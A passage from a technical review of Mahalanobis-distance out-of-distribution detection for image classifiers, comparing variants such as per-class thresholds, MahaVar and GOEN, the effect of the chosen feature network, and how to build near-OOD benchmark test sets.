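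They scale the features to length one and measure the distance to the predicted class rather than to the nearest class mean. They compare this distance with a threshold for that class, set to accept a fixed share of the training and validation pixels assigned to it. A single threshold worked badly because healthy tissue dominated the data and had smaller distances than most abnormalities, so a limit that accepted almost all healthy tissue rejected many known abnormalities.

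| Error | One threshold | A threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known abnormality labelled OOD | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| OOD tissue labelled as a known abnormality | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| OOD tissue labelled healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |

Part of the change comes from the different acceptance rates. For each approach, Graf and colleagues chose the rate with the fewest false alarms among those at which the detector missed at most 0.25% of abnormal tissue in the validation set. This rate was 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the class thresholds. Raising the rate would by itself make the detector reject fewer known abnormalities and accept more OOD tissue.

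The OOD results also combine apoptosis (the death of single cells), the near-OOD category, with staining and processing artefacts, which were far-OOD. They therefore don't show how often the detector recognised apoptosis. Graf and colleagues report that it flagged several unlabelled cells that a pathologist then confirmed as apoptotic, but this doesn't give a detection rate. The study is better evidence for using separate thresholds when classes have very different scores than for an improvement on near-OOD inputs.

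This approach requires enough held-out images of every class. With 100 images per class and a target of 95%, the acceptance rate for each class has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

### Is the smallest class distance enough?

MD computes a distance to every class and discards all but the smallest. Ray claims to prove that this loses nothing. The proof assumes that each class is Gaussian with a shared covariance and that OOD features are equally dense everywhere. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a given rate of false alarms then uses the density of the ID features:

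$$p(z)\propto\sum_c\pi_c\,e^{-d_c(z)/2}$$

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c and π_c is the share of images in that class. Ray's theorem states that this density depends only on the smallest d_c and falls as that distance rises.

The theorem fails in a small example with one feature and two equally common classes, which have means at −1 and 1 and variance 1. A point at 0 has a squared distance of 1 from both classes. A point at 1.9 has a squared distance of 0.81 from the class at 1 and 8.41 from the class at −1.

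| Point | Smallest squared distance | Density (up to a constant) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.341 |

MD ranks the point at 0 as more likely to be OOD than the point at 1.9 because its smallest distance is larger. The optimal test reverses this ranking because the density is lower at 1.9, where only one class contributes much, than at 0, where both do.

The proof wrongly treats an upper and a lower bound as an exact relation. If M is the smallest distance, Ray places the log density between −M/2 and −M/2 + log C, up to a constant. Two images with the same M can have different densities within those bounds. The lower bound is also wrong, because the class shares add up to one. With C equally common classes, the correct range is from −M/2 − log C to −M/2.

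This mistake matters little when there are many features. With 100 classes, the exact mixture score can differ from M by at most 2 log 100, or 9.2, apart from a constant, while the ID scores of a detector with 512 Gaussian features have a standard deviation of about 32. When the classes are far apart, the difference is almost the same for every image and doesn't affect the ranking. The exact mixture score takes almost no extra computation, since MD already computes all the distances, but it is unlikely to improve results much.

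The assumption that OOD features are spread evenly through the feature space is a bigger problem for near-OOD detection. Features of horse photographs, for example, cluster near those of other animals, so the optimal test has to divide the ID density by the OOD density. RMD approximates this test by using the background Gaussian as the OOD density.

### The spread of distances across classes

Kim and Yoon use the other class distances in a different way. They noticed that an ID image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, while an OOD image has more even distances. Their method, MahaVar, subtracts a multiple of the variance of the distances from the smallest distance, after scaling the features to length one:

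$$\mathrm{MahaVar}(z)=\min_c d_c(z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(z)\big]$$

For example, suppose there are four classes. An ID image has distances of 8, 20, 20 and 20 to them, and an OOD image has distances of 8, 12, 12 and 12. Mahalanobis++ gives both images a score of 8. The variances of the distances are 27 and 3, so subtracting α times the variance, with α = 0.1, lowers the ID image's score to 5.3 and the OOD image's to 7.7. The OOD image now ranks higher.

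The theoretical case for MahaVar relies on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues long after a classifier has learned to label its training images correctly, four things tend to happen:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and from one another. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
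3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean, measured from the overall mean.
4. The classifier's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Kim and Yoon use only the first two properties and allow some spread within classes. Under complete collapse, an ID image is at distance 0 from its own class mean and at squared distance K² from each of the others. The variance of its C squared distances is then (C − 1)K⁴/C². Small deviations from the class mean change this value only slightly.

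For features centred on the overall mean and then scaled to length one, Kim and Yoon derive the variance for any image when the class means have this regular arrangement:

$$\mathrm{Var}_c\big[\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^{2}\big]=\frac{4R^{2}}{C-1}\,\rho(z)$$

Here R is the length of each class mean, and ρ(z) is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. The variance is therefore lower for an OOD image only if more of its feature vector lies outside that span.

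This formula also implies that the method should fail when a feature vector points halfway between two class means. Such a vector lies in the span of the means, so the formula gives it the same variance as a class mean. For example, if a network represents a horse as partly cattle and partly camel, the variance term will not identify the horse as unfamiliar.

For the classifier derived from equally common Gaussian classes, d_c equals −2 times the logit of class c, plus a quantity that is the same for every class. That quantity doesn't affect the variance, so Var_c[d_c] is four times the variance of the logits. MahaVar therefore combines a distance with a measure of how strongly the logits differ.

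Its near-OOD results vary by dataset. The table gives AUROCs from Kim and Yoon's tests. TIN is Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD datasets for ImageNet.

| ID dataset and network | OOD dataset | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 87.19% | 87.73% | 87.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TIN | 88.31% | 89.09% | 89.64% | 90.61% |
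| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78.54% | 70.89% | 76.97% | 76.42% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TIN | 82.22% | 77.75% | 82.81% | 83.48% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SSB-Hard | 72.16% | 65.11% | 66.34% | 68.72% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NINCO | 79.98% | 78.55% | 83.11% | 84.44% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | SSB-Hard | 71.30% | 74.46% | 75.66% | 77.28% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | NINCO | 78.42% | 84.54% | 86.40% | 88.77% |
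| ImageNet, ViT-B | SSB-Hard | 69.03% | 69.33% | 72.51% | 73.06% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | NINCO | 78.08% | 84.58% | 87.19% | 87.54% |

MahaVar improved on Mahalanobis++ in all six ImageNet tests, but not on either CIFAR pair, and MSP remained better than both methods on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. The gains were smallest for the ViT-B. A fully regular arrangement of 1,000 class means needs at least 999 dimensions, and the ViT-B has only 768 features. Kim and Yoon don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may not be reliable.

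Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD validation images, which came from TIN for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD dataset, for the ImageNet networks. The gains on TIN therefore benefit from tuning on the same source, unlike those on SSB-Hard and NINCO. They acknowledge that such validation images are rarely available in deployment. Tuning on one kind of OOD data can also worsen detection of another. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data, adding the variance term lowered AUROC from 90.24% to 85.18%.

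They also tested a version that omits α and divides the variance by the smallest distance. They tested it only with the ResNet-50, where it scored 70.60% on SSB-Hard and 84.33% on NINCO, about as good as the tuned version or better.

The useful information seems to come from the distances to all classes, not just the nearest ones. When Kim and Yoon computed the variance for the ResNet-50 from only the 100 nearest classes or fewer, the tuned value of α was zero. It was also zero when they replaced the variance with the gap between the two smallest distances.

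### Features from more than one layer

Lee and colleagues fitted a separate detector at each depth of the network and added up the scores. Ray's method, GOEN, instead joins the features from two depths before fitting a single detector. It takes 128 features from the second of a ResNet-18's four stages and 512 from the last. A trained layer compresses these 640 features to 512, and the detector scales the result to length one and computes MD with a shared covariance.

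GOEN's final score, however, comes from a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with the similarity in direction to the closest class mean and the uncertainty of the softmax probabilities. Ray trains this network to separate CIFAR-10 images from 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of random noise.

Ray's test of the layers shows no near-OOD benefit. All the versions in this comparison used CenterLoss.

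| Version | CIFAR-10 vs 50 CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Features from both stages | 89.55% | 91.63% |
| Features from the last stage only | 89.67% | 89.88% |
| Both stages, final network trained on noise only | 89.14% | 92.22% |

The earlier features raised AUROC by 1.75 points on SVHN and by 1.23 points on images of random noise, both far-OOD. These gains are similar to the variation across five training runs, which had standard deviations of 1.34 and 2.13 points. Ray also chose the 50 CIFAR-100 classes because they have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, which removes many of the hardest near-OOD images.

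GOEN's advantage over the plain Mahalanobis detector (MD) looks much larger, but this comparison doesn't show how much the extra layer contributed. Without CenterLoss, GOEN's AUROC on the CIFAR-100 images was 90.79%, compared with 57.46% for MD. However, GOEN's network was also more accurate (93.11% versus 87.06%), and the two methods differ in how they scale the features and in the final score they use.

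### What each change assumes and needs

The AUROCs below are for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise. The networks differ between rows, so each result is comparable only with the baseline in the same row.

| Method | Assumption | What it needs beyond MD | Near-OOD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial distance | The informative directions have a known place in the ranking by variance | A cut-off, usually chosen with OOD images | 79.72%, tuned on test data (MD 74.98%) |
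| Marginal distance | Class labels are unnecessary | Nothing | 52.88% |
| ViM | OOD features extend outside the main subspace or produce low logits | The size of the subspace | 70.89% (MSP 78.54%) |
| One covariance per class | Each class is Gaussian with its own shape | Several images per feature in every class | 69.42% (shared covariance 65.65%) |
| Mixture model | Each class consists of several Gaussian groups | The number of groups and still more images, or restricted covariances | No result on this pair |
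| One threshold per class | Typical distances differ between classes | Held-out images of every class | No separate near-OOD figure |
| MahaVar | OOD features lie partly outside the span of the class means | A weight α, tuned on OOD images | 76.42% (Mahalanobis++ 76.97%) |
| GOEN | Earlier layers add information | A trained layer, and OOD or noise images for the final network | 89.55% on CIFAR-10 vs 50 CIFAR-100 classes (last stage only 89.67%) |

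## Choosing the network whose features are scored

All the scores described so far are computed from a feature vector, so they can use only the differences between images that the features preserve. Changing the network can therefore matter more than changing the formula. In Ren and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, switching from MD to RMD on a Wide ResNet added about six points of AUROC, while keeping MD and replacing the Wide ResNet with a fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT) added almost 20.

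### Two inputs with the same features

A classifier's training error depends only on how well it separates its own classes. Suppose an engineer trains a small network to tell cats from flat-fronted trucks, and the network computes a single feature from three measurements of each object.

| Object | Fur | Metal | Protruding front | Feature (fur − metal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
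| Truck | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Dog (never seen in training) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The third measurement is the same for cats and trucks, so it cannot reduce the training error. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore pushes the measurement's weight towards zero. The network then computes only fur minus metal, which equals 1 for both the cat and the dog. MD, RMD, ViM and MSP are all calculated from this number, so each gives the two animals the same score. A better covariance estimate or a different threshold cannot separate them.

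In practice, only some OOD images may be indistinguishable from ID ones. If a share q of them have features distributed exactly like ID features, and a score separates all the others perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=(1-q)\times 1+q\times\tfrac12=1-\frac{q}{2}$$

With one OOD image in five indistinguishable, the AUROC is 90%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced a similar case with real images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. In a plot of the features' two main directions of variation, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. That figure alone does not prove that the features lacked the information needed to detect the dogs, because uninformative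 directions can also hide a signal that is present. Telling these two causes apart requires training a classifier on the features of both groups to see whether it can separate them.

### The gain from large pre-trained networks in 2021

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* how much a different network could improve on the best published AUROC for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, which was then about 85%. They took networks that others had pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and computed plain MD and MSP scores.

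| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, MD | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, wider ResNet-101 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained without labels (DINO) | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |

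The larger BiT and the ViT-B/16 had nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than five points. Attention was not essential, since the MLP-Mixer has none and did almost as well as the ViT. Labels in the pre-training data helped. Fort and colleagues stopped training one ViT early so that its accuracy matched that of the DINO network, which was pre-trained without labels, and the ViT's AUROC was still 4.3 points higher.

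Even with an AUROC of 96%, the best detector rejected 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images when set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 37.7% for MSP. Some of the remaining errors came from mislabelled data. The OOD images that the detector scored as most typical included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer, followed by cars and trucks resembling the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100.

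One of the authors tried the task himself to find out how hard it is for people. A program showed him 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and he clicked on those he thought belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. He had only the ten class names and looked at no training images. In three sessions in April 2021, he classified 3,780 images and reached AUROCs of 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, with a weighted average of 95.90%.

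The known classes in this test were those of CIFAR-10, because ten names are easier to remember than 100. The human result should therefore be compared with the best ViT's 98.52% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, not its 96.23% in the harder direction. Even this comparison favours the network, because the person could only give a yes-or-no answer by clicking or not clicking. The human AUROC is therefore the average of two rates, the share of CIFAR-10 images selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone. A person who also rated their certainty might have scored higher. Fort and colleagues do not claim that 96% is the human limit, and one person's result could not establish it.

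In another experiment, they trained a linear classifier on the ViT's features, using the CIFAR-100 training images and a few labelled CIFAR-10 images. One image per CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.46%. The features therefore contained almost all the information needed to separate the two datasets, and most of MD's remaining error came from the score itself. Some of that information may have come directly from pre-training, since its 21,000 classes can include ones later treated as unseen.

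### Twenty-two networks on ImageNet

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), the revised version of *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, compares 22 publicly available networks using ImageNet as the ID dataset. The table gives FPR95 for nine of them, averaged over five OOD datasets and then separately for NINCO, a near-OOD set. "Last trained on" names the final stage of training before fitting the detector.

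| Network | Last trained on | Average, MD | Average, RMD | NINCO, MD | NINCO, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet (from scratch) | 45.7% | 45.0% | 55.7% | 51.6% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% | 64.1% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, after ImageNet-21k | 35.7% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-L (larger) | ImageNet, after ImageNet-21k | 25.3% | 26.9% | 32.2% | 27.2% |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet (from scratch) | 43.3% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 43.7% |
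| BEiTV2 | ImageNet-21k | 43.6% | 33.1% | 47.5% | 33.9% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| EVA02 | Unlabelled images | 53.4% | 44.0% | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 33.8% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 57.7% |

The three ViT-B networks have the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of training fairly well. Compared with training on ImageNet alone, broad pre-training followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet cut the average FPR95 under MD by ten points, while broad pre-training without fine-tuning raised it by 7.5 points. RMD removed most of that increase, which suggests that the pre-trained features already separated many OOD images but MD gave too much weight to variation within the ImageNet classes.

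Five of the 22 networks had no final training on ImageNet. RMD lowered the average FPR95 of four of them by between 9 and 20 points, but it raised that of the fifth, DINOv2, by 7.6 points and its FPR95 on NINCO by 15.3. On the other 17 networks, RMD lowered FPR95 by only 0.6 points on average and made six of them worse. A lack of labels in pre-training cannot fully explain the DINOv2 result, because RMD helped the version of EVA02 that had learned from unlabelled images. DINOv2 may encode new classes partly along directions in which the ImageNet class means barely differ, and RMD gives those directions little weight.

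None of these networks worked well on SSB-Hard, the hardest near-OOD data. The lowest FPR95 with either score was 58.3%, from a large network pre-trained with CLIP, so even that detector accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images.

Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to detection. The fine-tuned ViT-B classified 78.5% of ImageNet images correctly and DeiT3 classified 83.5%, but the ViT-B's FPR95 with MD was 7.6 points lower. The figures Janiak and colleagues list for 21 networks give a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and MD's average FPR95, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. A larger comparison by Li and colleagues helps explain why the correlation isn't stronger. Across 54 ImageNet networks, they found that the AUROC of MSP plotted against accuracy formed a nearly straight line among the less accurate networks. Above about 75% accuracy, where all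 of Janiak and colleagues' networks fall, the results on a near-OOD set scattered more widely and depended on the pre-training data.

They looked instead for a property of the ID features that tracks detection, and settled on the product of two numbers. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality m, roughly the number of directions in which features vary in the neighbourhood of an image. If r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for one image is

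$$m=-\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},\qquad k=50$$

and they average it over the dataset. The formula works because, in a region of m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r to the power m. The second number, |s|, measures how fast the within-class variances fall. It is the steepness of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the shared covariance, in order of rank. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, |s| is about 0.01, and a local dimensionality of 20 gives a product of 0.2.

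Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95 with MD, RMD and the background distance alone. The evidence is preliminary because Janiak and colleagues arrived at the product after correlating many measures with detection performance on these same networks. The pattern also applies only to comparisons between networks, not to changes in the features of a single network.

### Whether a best score can be predicted from the training method

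*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores, varying the training method as well as the network. The networks are VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned ViT. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. VGG-13 is trained with three methods, one of which is ordinary classification training with an added confidence output, and each combination is trained five times.

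The main measure was AUGRC, the share of images that are OOD or misclassified but that the system still accepts, averaged over all thresholds. The researchers ranked the scores within each setting and used the Friedman test to check whether average ranks differed by more than chance. They then used pairwise Conover tests to identify the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

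Mahalanobis++ beat MD in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% of those on the ViT, but rarely reached the top group. On the nearest OOD datasets, the largest logit and the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) led most often on VGG-13, while no single type of score led on the ViT. In a separate comparison of 47 ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while MD was best in 6%.

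The low ranking on the smaller datasets is weaker evidence against Mahalanobis scores than it looks. The pairwise tests did not correct for the number of comparisons. A correction would enlarge the top groups, so a score outside the reported group may belong in it. RMD was not among the 22 scores. The OOD datasets named in the set-up contain scenes, house numbers and textures, so "near" means the closest of these by CLIP features, not unseen classes chosen for their resemblance to known ones.

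The researchers also tried to predict which scores would work well on a new network from ID data alone. They fitted a model to VGG-13 networks that uses eight measurements of neural collapse to produce a shortlist of scores, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. On the near group, the best score on the shortlist had an AUGRC 0.93 above the best possible, compared with 2.08 for the best single score used everywhere.

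A shortlist of about eight scores has eight chances to include a good one, so a fairer comparison is with random shortlists of the same length, which averaged 1.46. The prediction still helped by about a third, but on fine-tuned ViTs and the 47 ImageNet networks it did about as well as a random shortlist. An engineer would also still have to choose one score from the list.

### The argument against feature-based scores

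Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such failures. They argue that the user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a Mahalanobis detector measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. An input can meet either condition without the other, and in their view no adjustment of the score can fix this. They divide the resulting errors into two main kinds.

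Features are *indistinguishable* when the network has not encoded what separates OOD from ID images. To estimate how much error this causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ImageNet and OOD features and tested it on held-out images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, and they count its remaining error as irreducible. They tested twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000 ID classes. Even the largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale image data, had an error above 5%. If simple overlap between ID and OOD features caused all of this error, more than one in ten OOD images would be indistinguishable from ID images.

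Features are *irrelevant* when they add noise to the distance without helping to separate ID from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the combined ID and OOD features and kept the number of them, from 32 to 256, that performed best. This selection, which uses OOD data, raised the AUROC of MD by more than ten points on average over four ImageNet networks. For the two ViTs, irrelevant features accounted for almost the whole gap between MD and the oracle. But the components chosen for one OOD dataset did not transfer to others. With a small ViT, the 32 that worked best on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. RMD and ViM did not solve the problem of irrelevant features either, since they gave little or no improvement over MD on the ViTs.

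Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional case to show that the best model of the ID data need not give the best detector. In their example, ID features follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD features follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by their squared distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by the feature itself, with high values counted as OOD, gives 92.1%, but this requires knowing that OOD features tend to be higher.

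The best reply uses the same example. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, ranking by the feature would give 7.9%, and the squared distance would still give 85.5%. An engineer who doesn't know on which side new inputs will fall has good reason to accept 85.5%, even though ranking by the feature did better in the original case. Li and colleagues are right that a detector fitted to ID data alone cannot be optimal for every kind of OOD data, but it can still be useful for many kinds.

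The critique proposes estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but this also requires an assumption about that distribution. RMD already assumes something about how the means of new classes vary. The critique shows that this assumption can fail, but it doesn't show that detectors make no such assumption.

The estimate of irreducible error can also be too high, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a Mahalanobis distance would detect. For example, if OOD features formed a ring around the ID features, the linear classifier would do no better than chance, while MD would separate the groups perfectly. Irrelevant features can be reduced, at least in part, without OOD data. In the *Systematic Analysis*, keeping only the main principal components of the training features improved MD in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. Li and colleagues'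 negative result for RMD comes from networks trained on ImageNet, where Janiak and colleagues also found little gain.

If a network gives in-distribution and OOD inputs the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. This part of Li and colleagues' critique concerns the network, and they accept that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. Their ResNet was trained on only three classes, so little in its training required it to learn what a dog looks like. The features of Fort and colleagues' ViT were distinct enough for a linear classifier to separate nearly all the CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100.

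### Checks that need no OOD data

An engineer who has several candidate networks and only ID images can still test some of what matters.

1. **Start from broad pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the ID classes.** Accuracy can rule out weak candidates, but it should not decide between good ones. If fine-tuning is impossible, compute RMD alongside MD, because MD often does badly on such networks.
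2. **Look for distinctions that the training labels did not require.** CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broad categories. One can fine-tune each candidate on the 20 categories, freeze it, and train a linear classifier on its features to recognise the 100 classes. A network that does well has discarded less of the detail that might identify a new class.
3. **Rehearse with known classes.** Leave some classes out of the fine-tuning, treat their images as OOD, and measure the AUROC of MD, RMD and MSP. Then train a linear classifier to separate half of the left-out images from ID images, and test it on the other half. If the linear classifier succeeds where the scores fail, try another score. If everything fails, try another network. Several different choices of left-out classes give a more reliable answer than one, and classes that the network met in pre-training will make it look better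 than it is.
4. **Compare distances on training and held-out images.** If the average squared distance of held-out images is far above the number of features, the fitted covariance describes new ID images badly.
5. **Use the product m|s| only to break a tie.** A lower value favours a network, but the rehearsal in step 3 measures detection itself and should take precedence.

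## Building a near-OOD test set

Leaving some classes out of training and treating them as OOD helps an engineer choose a network, but the final classifier has to learn those classes, so its test set needs unseen classes from another source. The five steps in building that set are choosing the ID classes, choosing the unseen classes, removing overlaps between the two, holding out validation data, and freezing the split. The splits that Zhang and colleagues chose for OpenOOD v1.5 illustrate each step.

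| ID dataset | ID test images | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet | 45,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

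### From ID classes to a fixed split

The ID classes determine which images can count as OOD, so their definitions must be precise enough to settle doubtful cases. For example, CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickups, so a photograph of a pickup can serve as an OOD image. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, add that a network should be able to learn from its training classes what kind of difference makes a new class. A network trained only on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks has little chance of learning this, so they recommend datasets whose classes are all variants of one thing, such as species of bird.

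Where possible, the unseen classes should come from the same source as the ID images, so that a detector can't pick them out by style alone. Each near-OOD group in OpenOOD includes one such dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a source, and SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A single dataset can also be split, for instance by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four, which keeps the style constant but leaves very few classes. Zhang and colleagues rejected two popular test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because resizing left artefacts that make detection trivial.

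Two datasets can contain the same class under different names. To avoid overlap with the CIFAR classes, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

Many detectors have settings that must be tuned on validation data separate from the test images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test set, so a detector tuned on these images is still tested on new OOD classes. For ImageNet, they set aside 5,000 ID images and part of OpenImage-O, which is a far-OOD set. An engineer who mainly expects near-OOD inputs should hold out near-OOD classes instead.

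Some methods also train on OOD images, which requires a third group of classes. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training classes overlapped with the test classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

The last step is to finalize the lists of image files before comparing any detectors, and to publish them. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found that the choice of datasets varied too much to compare results directly.

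### Counting classes instead of images

A test set with thousands of images can still give an imprecise result if it has few classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and published results for each class. For a ViT scored with MD, the share of OOD images accepted as ID averaged 27.5% and ranged from 0% for several classes to 98% for the Galápagos fur seal, which the network confuses with the ID class "sea lion".

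These 64 rates have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If the classes were a random sample of all the classes the classifier might be given, the average would have a standard error of 29/√64, or about 3.6 points. Treating all 5,879 images as independent would give 0.6 points, about six times too small. Improving the estimate therefore takes more classes, since more photographs of the same 64 would hardly help.

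Even the larger figure is only a guide, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes deliberately. As they point out, nobody can draw a random sample of every input a classifier might receive. They recommend publishing the result for every class, so that readers can check the kinds of input they care about. Per-class results also make comparisons between detectors more precise. Better results on most classes are more convincing than a better average that comes from a handful of them.

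### Three definitions of near

Near can mean similar in meaning, similar by some measurement on the images, or difficult for existing detectors.

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues classified datasets as near-OOD or far-OOD by what their images show. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD for CIFAR-10 because all three show distinct objects. Datasets of digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD.

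Vaze and colleagues built SSB-hard, the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, using distances in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, with "elephant" below "mammal" below "animal". Every ImageNet class has a place in this tree, and the distance between two classes is the length of the path between them. For each candidate class in a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, they added up the distances to all 1,000 known classes. They ranked the candidates by this sum to select 1,000 "hard" classes, with 50 images each, and 1,000 "easy" ones. AUROC was five to six points lower on the hard set than on the easy set. By contrast, increasing the number of randomly chosen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

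A drawback of summing the distances is that the sum can be large even for a class with a very close neighbour. Suppose the ten known classes are nine dog breeds and one mushroom. Two dog breeds are 2 steps apart in the tree, as are two mushrooms, and a dog is 12 steps from a mushroom.

| New class | Distance to the nearest known class | Sum of distances to all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Another dog breed | 2 | 9 × 2 + 12 = 30 |
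| Another mushroom | 2 | 2 + 9 × 12 = 110 |

Both new classes are equally close to their nearest known class, but the sum makes the mushroom look much further away. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so this ranking favours new classes from crowded parts of the tree. The distance to the nearest known class would better predict which unseen images a classifier is likely to confuse with known ones.

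Distance in a semantic tree also does not measure visual similarity. For a dataset of bird photographs, Vaze and colleagues instead used labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They described each species by how often its photographs show each attribute, then sorted 100 unseen species into three levels of difficulty by their similarity to the 100 known ones. This measure is closer to the visual information a classifier uses, but few datasets have such labels.

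The confusion log probability of Winkens and colleagues (2020) measures similarity with classifiers. They train several networks on labelled images from both datasets, so the networks learn the unseen classes along with the known ones. They then give the networks new images from the OOD dataset D and compute

$$\mathrm{CLP}=\log\left[\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{ID}}p_k(x)\right]$$

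where p_k(x) is the probability of class k, averaged over the networks. If the networks give the known classes a total probability of 10% on an average OOD image, the result is log 0.1, or −2.3. If they give them 0.1%, it is −6.9. Values closer to zero mean nearer datasets.

This measure does not depend on the detector under test, but it needs labelled OOD images for training. It is also an average, so a dataset in which one image in ten is indistinguishable from a known class and the rest are easy gets the same score (−2.3) as one in which every image is slightly confusing.

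### The circularity of grouping by difficulty

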